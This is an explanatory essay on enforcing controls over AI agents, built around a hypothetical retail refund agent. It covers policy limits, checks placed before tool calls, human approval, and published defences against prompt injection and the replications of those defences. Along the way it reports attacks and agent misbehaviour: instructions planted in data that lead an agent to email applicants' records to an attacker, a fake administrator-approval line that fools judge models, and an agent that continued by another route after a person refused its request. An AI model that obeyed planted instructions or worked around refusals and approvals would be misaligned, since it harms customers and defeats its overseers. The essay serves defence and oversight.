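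Exceptions need as much care as the rules. Say a manufacturer recalls a $260 oven, and the head of customer service wants the agent to refund it automatically for two weeks. An existing rule blocks refunds above $200. If denials always override permissions, adding a rule that allows the oven refunds will have no effect. She has to change the denial so that it blocks any refund above $200 unless it is for this oven, is no more than $260 and comes before the end date. The payment service should check that date against its own clock. If someone has to remember to remove the exception, they may forget, and the higher limit would stay in force.

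The other limits still apply. A customer who bought two of the ovens is owed $520, which exceeds the $300 daily limit, so her case needs a clerk or a second exception. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* assigns thresholds and exceptions to the people responsible for the obligation, so an engineer who raises a limit at a colleague's request is making a business decision that belongs to someone else.

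Each change to the policy should create a new version. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the version in force at every step, because a change can reach all agents at once and an auditor must judge each refund by the rules that applied when it was made. The record of earlier refunds must carry over to the new version. If a new version resets the counters at noon, a customer who has already received $300 can receive another $300 that afternoon.

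### Too tight and too loose

A limit of $5,000 an hour could be too low for the refund agent, even though it pays $48,000 a day, an average of $2,000 an hour. If customers write only during a ten-hour working day, the average during those hours is $4,800. An hour 20% busier than that would bring $5,760 in legitimate refunds, and the payment service would refuse $760 of them.

Doubling the limit to $10,000 would solve the problem but double the worst daily loss to $240,000. The retailer would do better with two limits, say $7,000 in each of the ten working hours and $1,000 in each of the other fourteen. That leaves room for busy hours and lowers the worst daily loss from $120,000 to $84,000.

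If a limit is too tight, people will look for ways around it. Clerks may approve blocked actions without reading them, and managers may issue so many exceptions that the rule no longer has any effect. If the limit is too loose, it may never block anything, and nobody will know whether it works.

The choice is harder when a rule relies on a judgment such as "contains personal information", which software often leaves to a second model acting as a judge. Ray ran a small agent through 949 tasks containing attacks, with and without a judge. The stricter of two judges cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. The more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, adding a sentence that claimed an administrator's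 approval raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Stronger models may well do better than these small ones, but unlike a rule that compares two numbers, they still require the deployer to choose how many good actions to block for each bad one caught.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting a new rule in flag-only mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets the action through. A few weeks of this would show the retailer how many legitimate refunds a limit would block, but not what the agent would do after a refusal. Ray's experiments suggest that the agent's response matters. Across 389 paired tasks, the stricter judge stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when it was present, because blocking one action had changed what the agent tried next. After the flag-only period, the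 retailer should enforce the rule on a small share of cases and watch how the agent responds when the payment service refuses a request.

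## Blocking an action before it takes effect

The retailer could enforce its $200 refund limit in the harness, in a separate policy engine or in the payment service. The location determines which refunds the limit can stop.

### Where a refund can be refused

Suppose the customer with the broken $60 kettle demands $250 and the model generates a request for that refund. The harness can discard the request, or it can send the amount, the customer and the order number to a policy engine and wait for a decision. If the policy engine approves the refund, the harness calls the payment service, which can run its own checks before it instructs the card network. The retailer can no longer block the payment once that instruction has gone out, though it can ask for the money back.

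A check can only use the information that reaches it, a limit that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines in its experiments. The harness has the whole conversation, so it can require an order lookup before any refund. The payment service receives refunds from every copy of the agent and every clerk, so the $300 and $5,000 totals should be checked there. If the retailer could build only one set of checks, it should put them in the payment service, because every refund to a customer's card goes through it.

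A refusal goes back to the model as text. If the model is told that the refund exceeds the price of the kettle, the agent can offer $60 instead. But refusals can leak information, and *guardscope* (2026) lists a published attack that works this way. If a customer tries strangers' order numbers, the refusal "this order belongs to another account" would reveal that a number is real. In that case the agent should get a refusal without a reason, and the full reason should go into the audit trail.

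### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for such checks since 1972, when James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. It described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt a program makes to use a resource. The mechanism must run on every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

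The first requirement is probably the hardest for the retailer. A clerk's refund screen, a script that retries failed payments and an engineer's console might each have a separate connection to the card network. Giving the card network's credential only to the payment service is more reliable than searching for these connections one by one, because every other program must then go through that service to pay anyone.

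To make the check tamper-proof, the retailer has to keep the policy, the counters and the checking code where the agent can't write to them. A check of the refund limits easily meets the size requirement because it takes only a few comparisons and lookups. A language model acting as a judge can't meet that requirement, however accurate it is, because nobody can test its response to every possible message.

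*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* extends the idea from each use of a resource to each step of the agent's reasoning, starting with its plan. That could catch a bad sequence of actions before any of them happen. It seems unnecessary for refunds, since planning a refund doesn't move any money.

Testing should follow the same priorities. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes an evaluation that first checks whether the enforcement software meets its declared obligations, and only then measures how agents perform with it. The paper states that "benchmark success cannot cure a conformance failure". Even if the harness refuses 10,000 oversized test refunds, the retailer still has no evidence about the retry script.

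### Therac-25 and the missing second check

A check in the payment service is useful even when the harness has a working one, because the harness check could later fail. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows the risk of omitting such backups. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was in the wrong position. The Therac-25's designers left out many of these and relied on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

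*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the causes of two accidents in Texas. In both, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the program was still setting the magnets. Part of the program did not register the correction, so the beam fired at X-ray strength without the metal target that should be in its path in X-ray mode.

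An accident in Washington State had a different cause. The program was supposed to check the machine's position whenever a certain variable was not zero. It added one to the variable on each pass, but the variable could hold only numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

The Therac-20's software also contained the Texas fault, but the machine's hardware kept the beam off, so the fault did nothing worse than blow fuses. After the accidents, the manufacturer's repair plan included an independent hardware shutdown.

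The retailer can get the same benefit without hardware by using a second check that won't fail for the same reason as the first. If the harness and the payment service share one library for comparing amounts, a bug in that library breaks both checks. A few separately written lines of code in the payment service would protect better than a second copy of a sophisticated engine.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

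Most agent frameworks have their own places to attach checks, so a company that uses several frameworks has to write the same policy several times. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), released as a public preview in 2026, is an attempt at a common format. It names eight points at which the program running the agent (the harness) should stop and request a verdict. The examples for the refund agent are invented.

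| Point | When the harness asks | Possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| agent_startup | Before a session begins | Confirm that the approved limits are in force |
| input | Once the user's input is ready | Remove a card number the customer typed |
| pre_model_call | Before the model gets its prompt | Keep other customers' records out |
| post_model_call | After the model replies | Reject a request for an unknown tool |
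| pre_tool_call | Before a tool runs | Refuse the $250 refund |
| post_tool_call | Once a tool's result is available | Strip a stranger's address from the result |
| output | Before the final reply goes out | Hold a promise of money nobody has paid |
| agent_shutdown | Before the session closes | Look for refunds left half-finished |

For a payment, the check at pre_tool_call matters most, because the money has already been sent by post_tool_call. A check at post_tool_call can still keep private data or a planted instruction from reaching the model.

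At each point ACS returns one of four main verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, and "warn" lets it proceed but records or displays a warning. "Deny" means the harness must block the action. "Escalate" sends it to an approver, and if no approver is available the harness must refuse it. The current documentation adds "transform", which replaces the text under review with an altered version. This suits redaction but would work poorly in the kettle case, because if the software changed $250 to $60 without informing the agent, the agent might still tell the customer that $250 was on its way.

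In its announcement, Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The deployer lists the policy, the tool and the point of interception in one file, called a manifest. Python and Node programs that load this file get the same denial when the agent tries to email an outsider, so a security team can review one policy for both.

ACS fails closed, meaning that it denies the action if the policy engine crashes or returns something unreadable. For the refund agent, this does little harm, because an hour without a working engine would delay about 33 refunds on an average day, and the retailer could pay them later. If ACS failed open instead, the agent could spend that hour paying refunds with no limits except those in the payment service.

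The guarantee is limited because ACS only returns a verdict, which the harness has to carry out. A harness that doesn't request a verdict, or doesn't act on it, gets no protection. ACS alone isn't a reference monitor, because whether the check is always invoked depends on the harness, and whether it is tamper-proof depends on who can edit the manifest.

ACS also keeps no memory between calls. The harness must supply a complete snapshot each time, including any information about earlier actions that the policy uses. To apply the $300 daily limit, the harness would have to fetch the customer's total for the day and include it. The payment service still has to reserve the money, because ACS can't prevent two copies of the agent from using the same total.

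Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, but a policy can use classifiers or language models, in which case its verdict is repeatable only if their outputs are. Neither the announcement nor the documentation includes measurements of how many bad actions ACS stops, so it is best treated as a sensible but unproven format for organising checks.

### Events that nobody can block

Some events that matter to the retailer don't pass through its software. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), by Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it can only observe. A refund is controllable, but a customer's next message, a bank's decision and the arrival of midnight are not.

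Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the system could produce, K the set of sequences that the specification allows, including unfinished ones, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if and only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

The left side takes each allowed sequence, adds one uncontrollable event to the end, and keeps the results that can really happen. All of these must still be in K, so no event the supervisor cannot block may lead out of the specification.

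Suppose the customer asks the retailer for a $60 refund and also disputes the charge with her bank. Call the refund p. Call the bank's reversal c, in which the bank takes $60 from the retailer and returns it to her. Each can happen once, in either order, so

L = {nothing, p, c, pc, cp}

The retailer's rule is that she mustn't get her money back twice, so

K = {nothing, p, c}

The payment service can prevent cp by checking for a reversal and refusing the refund if it finds one. It can't prevent pc, because the bank can still reverse the charge after the refund. Since pc is possible, ends in an uncontrollable event and lies outside K, the condition fails, and no check on the agent can enforce the rule.

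Ramadge and Wonham's theory also gives the largest part of a specification that a supervisor can enforce. Here that part is {nothing, c}, which means never paying a refund while the bank might still reverse the charge. Waiting until the customer can no longer dispute the charge could take months. The retailer would do better to change the rule so that if a reversal follows a refund, a clerk must contest the reversal with proof of payment before the bank's deadline. The new rule doesn't prevent the double payment, but it specifies how to recover from it.

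This limit is separate from the ones Schneider found, which came from the difficulty of detecting a violation in time. His monitors could halt any step, whereas the payment service can detect the violation and still be unable to stop it.

The longer an action takes, the more time uncontrollable events have to interfere with it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested controls on simulated robots in 1,000 randomised trials. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other methods that check in advance did equally well. When conditions drifted after an approved action had started, methods that checked only beforehand detected none of the resulting violations, while a monitor that kept checking during the action detected 61.3%. A single refund is over too quickly for this to matter much, but an agent that sends 2,000 emails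 in one batch should have each one checked.

### Approvals that go stale

A delay between the check and the action creates a similar problem. The delay is perhaps a second when two copies of the agent pay the same customer at once, but in ordinary business it can last for days. *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, from October 2026, calls this delay the evaluation–execution gap and gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a $4,800 payout, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but no longer fits the claim.

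Running the rules again just before paying would be enough in the insurance case, as the paper acknowledges, but not in every case. For example, a clerk might approve a $180 refund because the customer has returned a coffee grinder, and the warehouse might then report that the box was empty. The refund would pass a second check because it is still within all three limits, even though the reason for approving it no longer holds.

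The paper's remedy is to store each approval with the facts behind it. For the grinder, these would include the amount, the return, the clerk's authority and the version of the policy. All later events go into a log that nobody can rewrite. If an event changes one of the stored facts, the permission to pay lapses and the software decides again. Changing the fact back doesn't revive the old permission. Immediately before payment, the software checks that the permission is still current. It handles the check and the payment together so that no new event can enter the log between them.

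The authors tested this on 42 cases they wrote themselves, using scripted events instead of a live agent. An approval went stale in 15 cases, and the system caught all 15. It held 14 of the actions in time. In the other case, the facts changed after dispatch but before the effect was complete, so the system had to compensate for the action afterwards. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals caught none of the 15.

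These results show that the design works as intended, but not that it works better than a good alternative. The comparison system had no way to catch a stale approval, and the paper reports no test against software that reruns the policy before acting. Two of the four authors use runctrl.ai email addresses, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

The extra safety also took people's time. The share of proposed actions that went to a person rose from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43, and one harmless case needed a second approval because its amount had changed within the same limit. The added work depends heavily on which facts trigger a new decision. In a test with many irrelevant events, a version that treated every change to a case as important made 74 new decisions, while the version with a chosen list of facts made none. But someone has to choose that list, and if they leave out the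 warehouse report, the agent still sends the $180.

### Railway interlocking

Railways deal with stale approvals differently, by preventing the facts from changing. When a signaller asks for a route through a junction, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use and that the track is clear. It then moves the points, the movable rails that direct a train, and locks them. The signal can allow a train to proceed only after the interlocking has confirmed that the points are in position.

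The lock then stays on until the train has passed. If the signaller puts the signal back to red, the interlocking keeps the points locked until an approaching train has had time to stop, because the train may already be too close to stop at the signal. Without that delay, a train that had correctly obeyed a green signal might run over moving points.

Interlocking also fails closed. In a common design, a current runs through the rails to a relay. The relay drops if a train's wheels divert the current or if the power fails. In either case, the equipment treats the section as occupied and keeps the signal at red.

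The payment service can use a similar lock for facts that the retailer controls. Reserving money against the daily limit already works this way, and the service can also freeze the order while it pays. It can't freeze the customer's bank account or her dispute. Railways have a similar problem because a red signal doesn't physically stop a train, so they often keep a stretch of track clear beyond the signal. The retailer's equivalent is to accept some loss from double payments and keep it small.

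### What enforcement systems block

Three research systems give some idea of how well checks between a model and its tools work. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the simplest, a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule checks, before a money transfer, whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the model to reconsider, though the last leaves the decision to the model.

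One paper tested hand-written rules on 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 they missed, 58 came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the risky code. Excluding those 58, the rules missed 31 of 364 cases, which is consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. However, a flag only paused the code until a person reviewed it, and the paper's authors, who did the reviewing, let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they seemed harmless.

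On household robot tasks, AgentSpec prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. AgentSpec's rules for this test were written with the test's risks in mind, which probably makes the results look better. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. One rule that o1 wrote for the robot banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

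Writing rules for every task a general assistant might be given is a lot of work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls for each request and revise it as the agent learns more. Any call not on the list is blocked. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions contains another, compares each revision with the current list. Revisions that remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval. Only 6% of revisions in the paper's tests added permissions.

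The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages and other data that the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every added permission was approved automatically. With a careful person approving them, the share fell to zero. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, since an agent that can't follow the attacker's instructions is more likely to finish its own work. If the refund agent also failed to complete another 3.1% of its cases, clerks would have 62 more to handle each day.

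*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which changes the agent itself. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program listing the steps. Another reads the untrusted data but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the deployer's policies before every tool call. An instruction planted in the data may affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

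Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trustworthy, which doesn't suit the refund agent, because its user is a customer who may be lying. The retailer would have to supply the trusted request itself, for example "look up the order, decide whether the claim qualifies, and refund no more than the price to the original card". A customer could still persuade the agent to approve an invalid claim, but she couldn't make it email her another customer's records. Progent also lets a deployer set fixed rules that the rules it generates can't override, and these might be enough for a job this narrow.

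### What happened when others repeated the tests

Two groups with competing systems reran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code for 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, and *Kairos* (2026) averaged the results over the benchmark's four settings.

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
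| *SecureClaw* | Progent | At least 3.2% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the set-ups differ and a group testing a rival's system has little reason to tune it well. In both evaluations, though, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed far fewer tasks than Progent. Progent also protected against attacks in both, though less well than in its developers' own test.

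How much CaMeL reduces task completion may depend on the model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to groups of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and found that the reduction tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones.

They also found that running CaMeL on each agent left a gap. In one test, an agent fetched job applicants' details from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of those details in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. This failure was easy to miss in the benchmark's overall results, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it on each agent. Passing untrusted data through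 a separate channel reduced the success rate to zero.

Tasks sometimes fail because a strict policy forbids an action they require, not because the software is at fault. *Permission Denied* (2026) makes this point and identifies such tasks before evaluating any agent. A simple count of failures would include the refund agent's refusal to pay $450 for a returned coffee machine, even though the retailer's rule requires that refusal.

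CaMeL is also slow. In tests with the Qwen3-max model, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) likewise found delays 10 to 100 times as long on two other models. An extra 75 seconds on each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily cases would add about 42 hours of running time a day, so the retailer would need to run several copies at once. Progent uses fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. On AgentDojo, *AgentSys* (2026) measured 2.6 million tokens for Progent and 6.1 million for CaMeL.

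Most of these attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed with Progent in mind, including one that told the policy-writing model to permit all tools, and found that attacks succeeded only marginally more often. *guardscope* counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test also targeted Progent, and the defence held, but it used a single attack template. Before relying on any of these systems to guard $48,000 a day, the retailer should pay someone to spend a few weeks trying to get past it.

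## Asking a person to approve

A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken and attaches a photograph. The refund is within all three of the retailer's limits, so the payment service would pay it. But the photograph may show a different grinder, and a clerk could notice that. The retailer can add a rule that the service pays certain refunds only after a person approves them.

Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a condition on the agent's path. For a high-risk agent, an action that reaches outside the organisation counts as a violation if the path contains no approval step. Taken literally, this is too weak, because one approval would permit every later external action. If a clerk approved an email early in a case, the agent could go on to pay a refund that nobody had reviewed. The rule should require approval of the specific action the agent is about to take.

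### Which actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the forbidden actions and lets the low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier where the software notifies a person and waits perhaps 30 seconds for them to cancel. That wait would do little to prevent bad refunds unless a clerk was watching then.

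Looking up an order needs no approval. A refund sends money outside the company and is hard to recover, but a $15 refund can't do much damage. The retailer might ask a clerk to approve any refund that brings the total refunded on an order above $120, any customer's third claim in a month, and any claim that contradicts the courier's record. Because the limit applies to the total refunded, the agent can't avoid review by refunding $90 twice on the same order.

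The $200 limit should still apply to the agent after a clerk clicks "approve". It is a hard block, which nobody can override at the moment of action, whereas an approval request is a soft block that a person can click through, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 with warnings about a mistaken order.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example of an approval rule for a customer-service email agent. The rule specifies who approves, what they must do, when the request is sent and through which channel. In the example, a language model decides when to ask for approval. For refunds, ordinary code should make that decision.

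### Four hours a day

Suppose the retailer's criteria send 15% of the agent's 800 daily refunds to a clerk. That is 120 approvals, or four hours of work at two minutes each. The table shows what happens if the agent's volume grows tenfold.

| Daily refunds | Share a clerk reviews | Approvals | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 15% | 120 | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| 8,000 | 15% | 1,200 | 2 minutes | 40 hours |
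| 8,000 | 15% | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 4 hours |
| 8,000 | 1.5% | 120 | 2 minutes | 4 hours |

The retailer can hire several more reviewers, cut the time for each decision to 12 seconds, or send a much smaller share of decisions to a person. If nobody chooses, the 12-second review is the most likely result, because the queue grows while the staff stays the same.

### What the reviewer sees

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people typically took more than twelve seconds to decide, even when they saw almost no information. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file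 has an ordinary name.

The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, with each volunteer using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
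| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

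Real approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software approved actions automatically, often because users were tired of answering prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

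For the grinder, the clerk should see the photograph, the price, any earlier refund on the order, the customer's recent claims and the reason the case needs review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends also showing whether the action can be reversed. Apart from the photograph, these facts should come from the retailer's records, not the agent's summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A second model can review the agent's actions in place of the user, and the software hides the agent's explanations from this model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

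### What an approval covers

The clerk's approval should permit one payment of $180, for this order, to the original card. If the agent then requests $190, the clerk must decide again. The approval should expire at a fixed time, such as the end of the shift, or earlier if the facts behind it change, such as when the warehouse reports an empty box. If nobody answers a request, the payment service should treat it as refused and leave the case in the clerks' queue.

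Coding agents often allow much broader approvals, and some let the user approve a kind of action for a whole session or longer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, so it can do almost anything.

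Even a careful reviewer can misjudge what an earlier approval covers. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in real work, and the model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

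Refusals need a defined scope too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the clerk refuses the $180 refund, the payment service should reject any refund on that order until a clerk reopens the case. Otherwise the agent could request a $110 refund, which needs no approval.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

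Measuring approvers' attention requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 943.

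The human catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the hastier ones. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so a clerk responsible for her employer's money might do better.

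Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant on everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 7 let it announce their trip publicly.

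A reviewer may also approve a bad action because a machine proposed it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

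The experiment's suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so its results can't be used to predict how often a refund clerk would err. But the agent's proposed $180 refund is also a suggestion, and it is hard to tell from a photograph whether a grinder is broken. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

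*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. So although a retailer has good reason to doubt its reviewers, it has no reliable estimate of how many mistakes they will miss.

### Judgment or formality

Supporters of approval argue that a person can consider things nobody thought to write into a rule. Kaptein and colleagues agree that a person who sees the agent's whole path can exercise judgment "that no policy function can replicate". But they warn that a large group of agents will produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions.

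*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent works on a long task. That may be true of a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, but an agent handling a refund usually has only one payment for a person to approve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. A refund clerk who mostly clicks "approve" gets less practice at judging claims and may be unprepared when a difficult one arrives. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, so the effect on refund clerks is uncertain.

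The value of approval also depends on how many requests are bad. Suppose 6 of the 120 refunds should be refused. A clerk who performed like the volunteers with the best screen would stop four or five of them, but she would also refuse about 16 of the 114 legitimate refunds. A clerk who caught 13.6% of bad requests would stop about one. These figures are only illustrative, because the volunteers knew nothing about refunds and saw far more bad requests than a clerk would. But since a clerk can refuse more legitimate refunds than bad ones, the retailer should count both. A refused customer should be able to ask a different clerk to review the decision.

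### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. The retailer can test the clerk's review with seeded test cases, which are fake claims mixed in with the real ones. The payment service must recognise these cases and block payment even if the clerk approves them.

Two tests a day would take about four minutes and give the retailer 40 results in 20 working days. If the clerks caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. That is precise enough to tell whether approval is a working control or a formality. The tests also make bad requests more frequent, which may help clerks stay alert. They are useful only if they resemble real fraud and vary enough that clerks can't learn to recognise them.

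If the results show that clerks miss more late in a session, the retailer could split the 120 daily approvals among three people, so that none handles more than 40. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

### Sending fewer cases to a person

At ten times the volume, the retailer could keep two-minute reviews by sending only 1.5% of refunds to a clerk, but choosing the right 1.5% is difficult. Anthropic's reviewing model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also missed some of the 52 dangerous ones. Clerks should therefore also check a random sample of the refunds that the software let through, to find out what it misses.

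Asking people less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. In another of Yan's groups, participants set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until a request came up. They then saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the rate for people who reviewed everything, because these participants saw only the actions their rules sent to them.

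The agent can also decide when to ask. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Claude Code stopped for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These stops are useful, but the retailer can't rely on them as a control.

### A second person

If two reviewers each missed 40% of bad requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same request only 16% of the time. In practice, people tend to miss the same things. The approval counts for each action in Yan's study imply that two randomly chosen participants would both have approved about 20% of the excessive actions. That is still about half the rate for one person, but it assumes that neither sees the other's answer. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may simply agree.

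Two-person approval would double the time people spend reviewing the refund agent's actions, from four hours a day to eight. It makes more sense for rare decisions with large effects, such as raising the agent's $200 limit or creating an exception for a recalled oven. It also makes fraud harder, since a dishonest clerk would need a partner.

### Approving a plan

A reviewer can approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that work this way, including the coding agent Devin, which asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. However, they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

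An agent can depart from its plan unless software prevents it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Plan approval adds little to a case with one refund, but it suits a recall. The agent could list 50 customers who bought the $260 oven, and a clerk could check the list against the sales records in one sitting. The payment service would then accept refunds only for those 50 orders, at $260 each and once per order. The refunds would total $13,000 and would have to be spread over at least three hours to stay within the hourly limit.

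### Handing over a case

Sometimes a clerk needs to finish the work herself. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems. They distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, which puts the person in charge of the task. They point out that a good takeover control must also handle actions that are in progress or have just finished.

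Users of coding agents often intervene on their own initiative. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Interrupting works only if someone is watching, and nobody watches all of the refund agent's 2,000 daily cases, so the retailer also needs an automatic trigger. In Claude Code's automated mode, the agent stops and returns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the run.

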